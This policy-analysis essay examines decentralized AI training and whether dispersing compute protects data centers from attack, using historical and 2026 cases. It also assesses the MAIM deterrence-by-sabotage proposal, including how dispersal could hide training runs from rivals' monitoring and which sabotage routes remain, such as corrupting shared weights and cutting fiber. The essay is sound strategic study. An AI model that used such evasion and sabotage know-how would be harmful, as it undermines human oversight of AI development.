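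Pluralis-8B had more volunteers than it could use. Volunteers tried to join from 612 internet addresses, but the system admitted at most 60 contributors at a time, and 404 of the addresses never got in. The volunteers' machines were small, though, and all the chips in the run, including Pluralis's own, had a combined peak speed equal to about 40 H100s. If Pluralis had admitted everyone at once, the total would still have equaled only a few hundred H100s.

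Marin, an open research effort that began at Stanford, is training a 535-billion-parameter model on donated chips, although it publishes its code, data and training logs as it goes and would seem a natural candidate for internet training. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive had donated the compute. The run uses 11 racks of Nvidia chips for about three months and about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is almost six times the compute of the largest internet run.

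The world has plenty of chips, and many are idle part of the time. But most belong to large companies, which can use the same techniques to train on their own spare chips. Google DeepMind (2026) gives this as one purpose of Decoupled DiLoCo.

Everyone else has to buy or rent chips. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour per participant, the compute for Covenant-72B would have cost about $1.6 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost $1.7 billion at the same rate, and one of 5 × 10^27 FLOP about $17 billion. People who already own suitable chips could supply the compute for less, but they would still want something in return. Bittensor, the blockchain network on which both Covenant-72B and Macrocosmos's system run, rewards participants in its own cryptocurrency, so its training budget depends on what buyers will pay for that currency.

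### The case for faster growth

The developers of these systems expect much faster progress, and some of their reasons are good. Long, who works at Pluralis, argues that the cost of training matters less than the amount of compute a network can assemble. A network that pays its participants, as Bitcoin does, could assemble more than any single company and so train the best models. Many of the machines would already exist, needing no new buildings or cooling, and others could run wherever electricity is cheap. It would not matter if the machines spent much of their time waiting for data, since they would otherwise be idle. A network could also start by adapting existing models for narrow uses and grow from there.

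Bitcoin pays its miners continually, while a model earns nothing until it is good enough for people to pay for it. By then, a developer trying to build a leading model would have spent billions. Pluralis hopes to solve part of this problem by never giving any participant a full copy of the weights, so that the network can charge for using the model.

Cruz argues that splitting models will make training cheaper. Macrocosmos made its system about ten times faster in a year, and it plans to use older chips and rentals that the provider can interrupt, at discounts of up to 90 percent. He points out that the 16 rented chips holding one copy of Orion-100B cost $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a participant in Covenant-72B. But they also do less work. Counting pauses for synchronization, a dollar bought about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP in Orion-100B and 2.9 × 10^17 in Covenant-72B. So far, splitting has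 made it cheaper to join a run without reducing the total cost of training. The discounts could change that if the system can cope with frequent interruptions, which the Orion-100B run did not test.

Both groups on Bittensor are aiming for a trillion parameters. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan for a run of that size on the network that trained Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos's chief executive, Will Squires, replied "too slow" to a prediction that its system would reach a trillion between late 2026 and mid-2027, according to TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*.

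They may well succeed, because a mixture-of-experts model can have a trillion parameters without needing an enormous amount of compute. Marin's model has 535 billion, of which only 23 billion are active for each token. Training a model with twice as many active parameters on the same number of tokens would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 11 times as much as Covenant-72B took, but about a thousandth of what the largest training runs probably use today. It would cost around $19 million at the same rental price.

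## Does dispersal protect compute from destruction, as depth protects territory?

Dispersal makes an attack much less likely to destroy all of a developer's compute at once. It does not by itself reduce the share the developer should expect to lose, and it gives little protection against a failure that reaches every site. Territorial depth does more, because it also wears down an invading army.

### What depth does for a defender

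Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who served with the Russian army when Napoleon invaded in 1812, devoted a chapter of *On War* to deliberate retreat into the interior of a country. The defender puts off the decisive battle and falls back, staying close enough that the invader has to keep his forces together. The invader loses men to hunger, sickness and exhaustion on every march, and has to leave others behind to guard his supply roads. The defender retreats toward his own depots and reinforcements. Napoleon crossed the border with a main army of about 300,000 men and reached Moscow less than three months later with about a third of them. Only a minority of the missing men had been lost in battle.

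Clausewitz acknowledged that a long retreat lets the invader strip the land he crosses and looks like defeat to the defender's own people. He thought the method worked best in a large, thinly farmed country with a loyal population, conditions that few countries besides Russia meet.

The later Roman Empire may have practiced something similar. Luttwak, in *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire*, attributes to it a defense in depth made up of frontier, regional and central reserve forces. Invaders could cross the border, but strongholds held out behind them until a mobile army arrived. Luttwak credits this system with sustaining the western empire until the fifth century and the eastern one much longer. Historians have argued ever since about whether the Romans planned any of it, though the mechanism is clear enough even if they didn't. According to Wheeler (1993), the historian Ferrill counts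 two Roman systems instead of Luttwak's three and dates defense in depth from Constantine.

Depth protects territory this way only if the attacker weakens as it advances, the defender gains time and has reserves to bring up, and no single position is so important that losing it decides the war. Clausewitz's version also requires an army that can move. Russia, for example, lost Moscow but kept the troops that had been defending it.

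Depth means that an attacker has to get past one layer, or one stretch of ground, before it can reach the next. A single campus can have depth if it has interceptors, then blast walls, then backup generators. Dispersal only means that things are in different places. An attacker with long-range weapons can strike those places in any order, so a hundred scattered buildings may have no depth. Redundancy means spare capacity, so ten sites that are all fully busy are dispersed but not redundant. Hardening makes one site more difficult to damage, for example with concrete, earth or air defenses.

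### German aircraft factories, 1943–44

Germany's aircraft industry is the best-documented case of a country dispersing production under attack. Allied bombers struck aircraft plants during 1943, then hit every one they knew of in late February 1944 and the weeks that followed. The Germans broke up their large works and moved the machinery into small factories, forests and tunnels. By the usual count in histories of the campaign, 27 main airframe works became 729 smaller plants.

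German aircraft production rose during the bombing. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), the German air force accepted 15,596 aircraft in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944. It accepted more in March 1944, just after the heaviest raids, than in January.

Dispersal was only part of the reason. The industry had far more factory space than it needed when the raids began, and the government gave fighters priority over larger aircraft. Bombs also did much less damage to machine tools than to the buildings around them, so workers could often dig out the machines and reuse them.

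The German ball-bearing industry followed a similar course. Plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, and a raid in August 1943 cut their production to 35 percent of its earlier level by September. American bombers returned in October without fighter escort and lost 62 of 228 aircraft. They did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months, and the Germans used the pause to disperse the industry, redesign equipment and draw on their stocks. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

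Distance weakened the attacker at Schweinfurt, much as Clausewitz would have expected, because the bombers had to fly beyond the range of their escorts and back. It also gave the defender four months before the next raid.

But the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's own *Aircraft Division Industry Report* lists plant dispersal among the most important effects of the bombing, because it was a burden the attacks imposed on Germany. A factory that had made a whole aircraft under one roof now depended on trains to bring wings from one place and engines from another. In September 1944 the Allies began heavy attacks on the railways. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 cars in mid-August to 214,000 in early March 1945. The Survey judged the railway attacks to be the decisive blow to the German economy as a whole.

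Fuel was an even narrower bottleneck. Aviation gasoline came mostly from a limited number of synthetic fuel plants that were too large to hide in forests. Their output fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. Germany had dispersed aircraft production very successfully, and fighter production peaked around September, but the country lacked the fuel to fly many of its aircraft.

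Dispersed compute would depend on fiber roughly as the aircraft plants depended on railways, and on electricity as the aircraft depended on fuel. Ukraine made a similar tradeoff in 2022, when it moved government data to foreign clouds to protect it from Russian missiles. Atlantic Council (2026) describes the result as total dependence on contested network routes.

### The strikes of March 1, 2026

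On March 1, 2026, at the start of the Iran war, Iran hit two Emirati data centers with drones. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies. Amazon reported structural damage and loss of power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Servers are more vulnerable to these kinds of damage than machine tools such as lathes.

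Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that can take over from one another. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this arrangement guards against a local failure such as a fire or a power cut. The drones disabled two of the UAE region's three zones together. The third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two, according to an Amazon statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

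Losing two zones out of three is much worse than losing one. If each zone normally runs at two thirds of its capacity, any two can carry the whole load at full capacity, but one alone can carry only half. Many shared databases also stop accepting changes when two of their three copies are lost, because two copies must confirm each change.

The outages spread to several large banks, payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that Careem moved to another region overnight. Some government agencies, banks and hospitals had to wait, because the law required them to keep their data inside the country and they could not move it to AWS's undamaged data centers on other continents.

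Repairs have taken longer than Amazon first suggested. On April 30 it expected them to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. On September 15 it said it could not restore resources and data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. The whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Amazon was still replacing equipment and gave no completion date.

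The damage in Bahrain grew because Iran attacked again. Cruise missiles struck the site months after the drones did, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and Iranian state media claimed the missiles had destroyed it. A backup in the same war zone could be destroyed in the next attack. Amazon says most customers recovered by restoring their systems in other regions, from backups or data they could still reach.

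### A campus becomes a network

The war has led the UAE to revise its plan for a single AI campus of 26 square kilometers and 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other American companies as partners. The project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is still going ahead at the original site, with extra protection from air attack.

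That location was not public until April, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of it and a caption boasting that nothing stays hidden from them. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed the map was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been attacked by Iran during the war.

To harden the facilities, officials are considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and underground construction. They may put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final or what it would cost. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned.

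The new plan adds dispersal and hardening but almost no depth, because everywhere in the UAE is within about 500 kilometers of the Iranian coast, well inside the range of Iran's missiles. The mountains are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. A tunnel there may still be the safer choice, but its protection would have to come from the rock.

Investors have also noticed the risk. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity but had not signed a lease by mid-September. Pure Data Centre Group, a British developer, paused its investment in the Middle East. Insurance has become more expensive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be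 targets if fighting resumed.

### Three Russian sites in four days

Ukraine's attacks on Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, suggest that placing sites much farther apart than Amazon's closely spaced zones may not protect them any better. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, in three different regions, within four days. *드론 한대에 도시 멈췄다…전쟁 표적 된 데이터센터* (윤, 2026) reports that the last strike, on October 11, destroyed thousands of servers. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating cities.

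The sites Ukraine hit housed Yandex's three supercomputers. Their Nvidia A100 chips would be hard for Russia to replace under American export controls. The following week Ukraine hit another data center, which Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

Vladimir is about 180 kilometers east of Moscow, farther than Napoleon's army got. Russia was Clausewitz's main example of depth, but its depth could not protect three buildings in Vladimir from drones. Unlike an invading army, a drone needs no food, does not have to guard the roads behind it and does not have to return. Dispersal may have delayed the damage by a few days, which would be enough time to copy data to another site but not to build one.

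Three sites support only a limited conclusion. Ukraine had been attacking targets inside Russia for years and knew where these sites were. A company with thirty sites, or with sites the attacker could not find, might have kept more of its service running.

### The odds for one campus and for ten sites

A simple calculation shows what dispersal can and cannot change. Suppose that an attacker has a 30 percent chance of destroying any site it attacks. With one campus, the developer loses everything 30 percent of the time. Now divide the same chips equally among ten sites, and assume that the fate of each is independent of the others:

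chance of losing all ten = 0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006, or about 6 in a million

chance of losing at least one = 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

expected loss = 10 × 0.3 × one tenth of the chips = 30%

Dispersal has not changed the average number of chips the developer loses, but it has almost eliminated the worst outcome and made some loss nearly certain.

Suppose next that there is also a 5 percent chance of a common cause, some event that disables every site together. The chance of losing all ten sites is then:

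0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000006 ≈ 5%

This is more than 8,000 times the earlier figure but still much lower than the 33.5 percent for a single campus facing the same two dangers, so the common cause weakens the case for dispersal but does not eliminate it. The expected loss is 33.5 percent whether the compute is dispersed or on a single campus.

Whether ten sites are better than one depends on how much compute the developer needs to keep. The table gives the chance of being left with too little.

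| Compute the developer needs | One campus | Ten sites | One campus, with common cause | Ten sites, with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any at all | 30% | 0.0006% | 33.5% | 5% |
| At least half | 30% | 5% | 33.5% | 10% |
| At least 80 percent | 30% | 62% | 33.5% | 64% |
| All of it | 30% | 97% | 33.5% | 97% |

A developer that needs at least 80 percent of its chips is twice as likely to fall short with ten sites as with one. This matters to a company in a close race because losing three of its ten sites would make the remaining work take about 43 percent longer, and that delay may be all the attacker wanted. A government that needs only some of its compute to survive a war, for example to keep running a finished model, should strongly prefer ten sites.

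Most of the protection against total loss comes from the first few sites. With the 5 percent chance of a common cause, the chance of losing every site is 13.6 percent with two sites, 5.8 percent with four and 5.0 percent with ten. A hundred sites would do no better than ten. A developer with four sites would reduce the risk more by halving the chance of the common cause, which would lower the risk to 3.3 percent, than by adding sites.

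The 30 and 5 percent figures are invented, and the calculation makes two assumptions that are doubtful in war. The first is that a small site is as hard to destroy as a large campus. A small site will probably have fewer guards and weaker air defenses, though it could also be easier to overlook. The second is that attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently. An attacker that gets one type of drone through at the first site will send the same type to the second. Yandex's three losses in four days look much more like the result of a single campaign than three independent events.

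### What all the sites share

Fiber, power, software, synchronizers and spare parts can each be the common cause in the calculation. They differ a good deal in how long the damage lasts and whether the chips survive it.

Fiber is the closest equivalent of the German railways. Cutting it leaves every chip intact but stops the sites from training together. Two cuts would split Epoch AI's ring of 23 sites. Repairs on land usually take hours or days, so an attacker would have to keep cutting, as Allied bombers had to keep returning to the rail yards. Training methods that need only occasional synchronization reduce this danger because they can run on ordinary connections, which are far more common than dedicated high-capacity routes. A developer could also give each site separate work until the link was repaired.

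Power is a more serious problem. All 23 sites in that design are in the eastern United States, most of which shares one synchronized grid. In August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. A data center with its own gas turbines can survive a blackout, but several such sites may draw on the same pipeline. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that attacks on AI data centers can themselves set off failures in connected infrastructure. A grid that suddenly loses several gigawatts of demand has to cut generation quickly, or the surviving sites could lose power too.

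Distance does not protect against software failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. A company that runs twenty sites with the same control software could lose all of them to one bad update, or to an intruder with the right password. Synchronization makes dispersed training more vulnerable still. If an attacker corrupts the shared weights, every site receives the corrupted version at the next exchange. The developer can restore an earlier saved copy, but only after someone notices the problem.

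The synchronizer in Decoupled DiLoCo is another obvious target. If an attacker destroyed it, the separate groups of chips could go on training, but their copies of the model would drift apart. Google's tests of random chip failures don't show what would happen if someone attacked this shared part. A developer could fix the weakness by keeping a standby synchronizer in another region, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a campus.

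Spare parts may be the hardest shared dependency to remove. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, points to copper, transformer steel and photonic components, which both data centers and the military need. An operator with ten damaged sites would order transformers for all of them from the same few manufacturers as everybody else. Amazon had only a handful of damaged buildings in the Gulf, and after six months of work it still could not name a reopening date. If a war damaged data centers in several countries, or stopped chip production in Taiwan, even a well-funded operator would have to wait for replacement parts.

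Ten sites with ten different owners, grids and software systems would share fewer weaknesses. They would also cost more and be harder to run as one machine. Anthropic's rented sites are closer to this arrangement than most, but most of their chips come from the same Taiwanese factories.

### The case for one defended campus

Air defense is much easier to concentrate than to spread out. Clausewitz made a similar point about the cordon, a long line of small posts meant to protect a whole district directly. He thought it could stop only a weak attack, because a strong enemy can choose one post and overwhelm it.

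Suppose a defender has 20 interceptors, each able to stop exactly one missile, and any missile that gets through disables the site it hits. The defender can put all 20 interceptors around one campus or two at each of ten sites. An attacker needs 21 missiles to disable the campus but only three to disable each small site.

| Missiles fired | Loss with one campus | Loss with ten sites |
|---|---|---|
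| 3 | None | 10% |
| 12 | None | 40% |
| 20 | None | 60% |
| 21 | Everything | 70% |
| 30 | Everything | Everything |

The campus does better against attacks of three to 20 missiles, and dispersal helps only against attacks of 21 to 29. Real interceptors sometimes miss. A real campus also has many buildings, so one missile would disable all of it only by hitting something they share, such as the main substation. Dispersal would do better than it does here if the attacker could not find some of the small sites, or if one battery could cover several of them.

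The campus's weak point is that its defense fails abruptly. Its owner would have to know in advance how many missiles and drones an enemy could send, and drones are cheap enough that the enemy can send more. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* expects megacampuses to become high-value strategic targets.

Defending compute is cheaper than duplicating it. American Security Project calls for at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI compute by 2030, and $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion would buy about 13 gigawatts. The $2 billion is about a twentieth of the cost of one gigawatt campus. No company would leave 13 gigawatts idle as a reserve while customers want more compute than it can supply. In an emergency it could turn away customers and use the chips that served them for training, so large companies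 do have a kind of reserve.

Burying a data center protects its chips better than its operation. A gigawatt of electricity turns into a gigawatt of heat, which the operator has to release outside. Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud AI becomes target* notes that an enemy can find and disable the exposed cooling equipment. The site would then have to shut down, but its chips would be safe underground. Protecting them is valuable because servers and network equipment make up about two thirds of the cost of a campus and are the hardest part to replace. The lesson from the German experience that applies best here is that machines can be used again if they survive the loss of their building.

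A government can combine dispersal with defense by spreading its compute across a few distant sites and defending each one. The calculation above suggests that most of the gain from dispersal comes with the first three or four sites, and a government can afford serious air defenses for four. It could not afford them for 500 sites as small as low-bandwidth training might allow, so it would have to rely on the enemy not finding them.

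Dispersal would not protect the sites legally either. The laws of war permit an attack on a civilian object only if its destruction offers a definite military advantage. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that this judgment must not depend on whether a data center has backups elsewhere, so copying its work to another site would not make it an unlawful target.

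### Where the comparison with territory breaks down

The condition that attackers weaken as they advance fails most clearly. An invading army shrinks as it moves forward, but a missile is as destructive at the end of its flight as at the start. Distance still gives some protection, because longer-range weapons are scarcer and more expensive, and a longer flight gives defenders more warning. A campus in Tennessee is out of reach of most drones that threaten one in Abu Dhabi. But in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and launched them close to several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometers from the front. An article in War on the Rocks argues that, because long-range weapons have spread, states should now measure strategic depth by the resilience of their data and compute. That seems too strong, since Amazon's customers recovered by moving their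 work out of Iran's reach.

The time gained through dispersal helps a defender only if the defender can use it. Russia in 1812 could call up recruits and wait for winter. An AI developer under attack has no comparable reserve of chips, and building a gigawatt campus takes at least a year even in peacetime. Delay may favor the attacker, who can build more drones in a month while the developer waits for electrical transformers.

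Dispersal can keep the loss of any one site from being decisive, but only if the developer puts a whole copy of the model at every site. If it divides the model's layers among ten sites instead, losing any one of them disables the whole model, as losing a single campus would. A developer like SpaceXAI would fail this test because most of its compute was in one place, Memphis, at the end of 2025.

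Clausewitz's defender could also retreat and win back lost territory later. Chips cannot retreat, and once destroyed they cannot be recovered. A model is fairly easy to move, however. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send to another continent in 27 minutes. Adding the optimizer's working data, which a developer needs to resume training, would bring this to about 80 minutes. A developer that sent a full copy every few hours would lose less than a day's progress if an attacker destroyed the campus, and could continue the run wherever it found enough chips.

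## Would dispersal weaken deterrence by sabotage?

Dispersal would weaken deterrence by sabotage, because no state can credibly threaten to disable a project that it cannot find or stop. Dispersal would also give rivals less to gain from attacking in a crisis. The most dangerous time would probably be just before a state disperses, when its rival can still hit most of the compute in a few places and expects to lose that chance.

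### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed the best-known version of deterrence by sabotage and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, could dominate all the others. A state that lost control of such a system would endanger everyone. The scheme works as follows:

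1. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects, through espionage and perhaps through agreed inspections.
2. If a project looks like a bid for dominance, a rival warns its owner and then sabotages it. The rival starts with covert interference and moves on to open cyberattacks and, if those fail, to physical strikes on data centers or power plants.
3. Every state expects this response, so none of them makes the bid.

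Hendrycks has named one activity that should trigger sabotage, an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

The threat of sabotage depends on data centers that rivals can see and damage. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore advises against hardening them. It cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses so that each stayed open to attack. It also calls for large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people and be less likely to start a wider war.

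Building a campus far from civilians makes the threat of sabotage easier to believe, but it also makes an attack more tempting. Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND mentions in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state that wants to discourage attacks can do the opposite and put likely targets near civilians, so that a strike looks more likely to escalate. In practice, companies choose sites for their power supply and permits, which is why the largest campus in the world is in Memphis.

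### Finding a dispersed project

Critics of MAIM think dispersal would make projects harder to detect, though they have different kinds of dispersal in mind. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that spreading chips across sites for distributed training, or putting them in underground data centers, could let a state develop advanced AI in relative secrecy. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is concerned about dispersal across organizations, because spies would have to follow at least a dozen American labs that develop leading models, some of them at several sites.

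Arnold's kind of dispersal already exists, but a few dozen large sites would still show up on satellite images. The secret network that Wildeford and Delaney describe does not exist, and nobody has trained a leading model on a network of sites small enough for satellites to miss.

Dispersal could also cause false alarms. Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistaking this for a race to superintelligence. Thirty medium-sized data centers look much the same from above whether each serves its own customers or all of them train one model. Dedicated fiber between the sites would be a clue, but low-bandwidth training doesn't need it. Even for a single known site, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists as an open question whether a government could detect a training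 run by monitoring the nearby power grid.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on AI-assisted inspections to address the problem in "the far future", when development may need less centralization. Arnold replies that these tools don't exist and may arrive too late. Google's training run across four regions suggests that this future may not be so far off, although the model was tiny compared with leading ones.

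### Disabling a dispersed project

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, doubts that either the United States or China could carry out the threat. He says neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He is probably right about a whole national industry, since around four fifths of the world's AI compute is outside the ten largest campuses. His argument is less convincing for a single project, such as SpaceXAI, which had most of its compute in Memphis at the end of 2025. An attacker would not have needed hundreds of missiles to stop training there.

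It is also hard to reach every machine with a cyberattack. David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. Dispersed chips of different makes, run by different companies, would be even harder to damage all at once, and operators could switch off the power when they noticed an attack. Developers can also restore a sabotaged model from an earlier copy. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the two sides kept sabotaging each other, which slowed AI development but never halted it.

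Whether a delay is enough depends on what a state hopes to gain. Suppose that a successful bid for dominance is worth G to the state that makes it, and that a failed bid costs it L, both compared with holding back. The bid is worth making if:

chance that rivals stop it < G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain is ten times the loss, rivals must have at least a 91 percent chance of stopping the project to deter it. Dispersal that lowered their chance from 95 to 90 percent would remove the deterrent. A cautious government might still hold back, as Abecassis points out, because leaders often avoid large risks even when the average result looks favorable.

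The loss from a failed bid, L, may also be small. Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman have argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having rivals destroy it. L would then be close to zero, and the threat of sabotage alone could not deter the state. A rival would have to threaten something else the state values, which means threatening a wider war.

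### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that leading AI projects are vulnerable now and would take a long time to protect. They depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. A state that hardened its projects would have less money and time for research, so the threat of sabotage would slow them even if nobody carried it out. If the state also refused to negotiate, its rivals would have ample evidence of hostile intent.

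The argument about cost is good for underground data centers but poor for several large sites joined by fiber, because the fiber adds little to the total cost. Hiding compute in hundreds of small sites would cost far more, since achieving the same result would probably take much more computation.

Rivals would find it hard to infer hostile intent from dispersal because companies already spread out their data centers to find enough electricity. A rival that treated new sites as preparation for a bid for AI dominance would be alarmed most of the time. Burying a data center under a mountain is a clearer signal, but the United Arab Emirates is considering doing so for protection against Iran.

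One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded more than Hendrycks and Khoja do, agreeing that a state could undermine the scheme by dispersing and hiding its compute. The commenter suggested that states might therefore agree to keep compute centralized even after the technology no longer required it. Under such an agreement, governments would have to make private companies give up a useful technique so that a foreign power could attack them more easily. Mueller observes that the size, redundancy and private ownership of American AI would make it hard to keep vulnerable on purpose.

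Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who want the United States to race ahead should invest in distributed training, in case development has to go underground. He says people who prefer MAIM should instead favor remote data centers and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on and stop it without missiles. He estimates about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will delay American AI by at least six months.

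### Why nuclear forces are different

During the Cold War, weapons that could survive an attack made both sides safer. A country that can destroy its enemy's missiles on the ground has a reason to fire first, and so does the enemy that expects to lose them. Submarines removed that reason, because enough of them would survive to retaliate. Strategists call a standoff crisis-stable when neither side can gain by striking first, even when tension is high.

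It is tempting to conclude that data centers should be survivable too, but they have a different role in MAIM:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| The threatened response | Retaliation afterwards | Sabotage beforehand |
| What has to survive | The weapons for retaliation | The means of sabotage |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |

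In the analogy with nuclear deterrence, data centers correspond to cities. Dispersing them is like building a missile defense because it protects the state making the bid. Dispersal weakens a rival's ability to sabotage the project, which corresponds to the submarine.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace by making a first strike futile. MAIM instead requires both sides to keep a first strike ready and to use it on uncertain evidence. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient.

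Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption, not retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, and say it should not have to meet the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. Their main disagreement with Mazarr is about how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps that would give nobody a decisive lead. In that case, states have little need for sabotage, and dispersal does not make them less secure. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years. If so, dispersal could remove the last way to prevent that short of a major war.

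Nuclear weapons could resolve this disagreement. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI could not make a state highly confident of destroying all of an enemy's well-protected nuclear forces, because submarines, mobile launchers and decoys would leave some doubt. A country with such forces could let a rival's dispersed project continue, since the rival still couldn't safely invade it after winning the AI race. But leaders would have to believe this, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect superintelligence to threaten nuclear deterrence.

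### A few large sites

Partial dispersal, from one campus to perhaps four or twenty large ones, would leave a project visible but make it much harder to destroy with missiles. A strike on one remote campus might look limited, but strikes on twenty places across the United States or China would look like the start of a general war.

Dispersal could make nonlethal sabotage easier. If the sites train together over dedicated fiber, a saboteur can stop or spoil the whole run by cutting cables or corrupting the shared weights. This kind of dispersal therefore weakens the threat of missiles but preserves, or even improves, the quieter options that states would try first under MAIM. Low-bandwidth training would make cutting cables less effective.

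Dispersal is also a poor deterrent against attacks that carry almost no risk for the attacker. Mueller notes that such an attacker may as well try, even if the chance of success is tiny. A government that spreads its compute over twenty sites should still expect hacking attempts at all of them.

If cheap sabotage fails and missiles can't reach enough sites, an attacker might turn to methods that work almost regardless of the number of sites. Delaney's list includes nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power grids across the continental United States. He thinks a few such detonations could set AI development back by years. Only a desperate state would attack a nuclear power this way, but dispersal would leave an attacker with fewer moderate options.

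### A single large final run

MAIM works best against a project that needs one enormous training run on closely connected chips. The chips are easy to find, and the run has to last for months. Even so, the threat weakens as the run nears its end. Suppose that every site has a complete copy of the model, that the surviving sites carry on at a speed proportional to their chips, and that the operator can't get replacements. Destroying a share f of the chips then causes the following delay:

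delay = time left × f ÷ (1 − f)

The table shows how much an attacker would have to destroy to cause a six-month delay, the minimum that Delaney counts as successful sabotage.

| Time left in the run | Share of chips to destroy | With 4 equal sites | With 20 equal sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 33% | 2 sites | 7 sites |
| 3 months | 67% | 3 sites | 14 sites |
| 1 month | 86% | 4 sites | 18 sites |

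One successful strike on a single campus is enough at any time before the training run ends, but an attacker facing twenty sites has to hit more of them the longer it waits for better evidence. The operator could further shorten the delay caused by an attack by moving chips from serving customers to training. Once the run is over, the operator can copy the weights to another continent within hours, so destroying the chips that trained the model no longer removes it.

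The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks proposes as a trigger for sabotage may not involve a single large training run. Its thousands of AI researchers would be copies of a finished model, and running those copies is the easiest kind of AI work to disperse. They would also need chips for experiments and for training their successors, which could keep much of the work on large campuses. But if the decisive step is mostly inference, a state could spread it over existing data centers without a new training method.

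### Striking before a rival disperses

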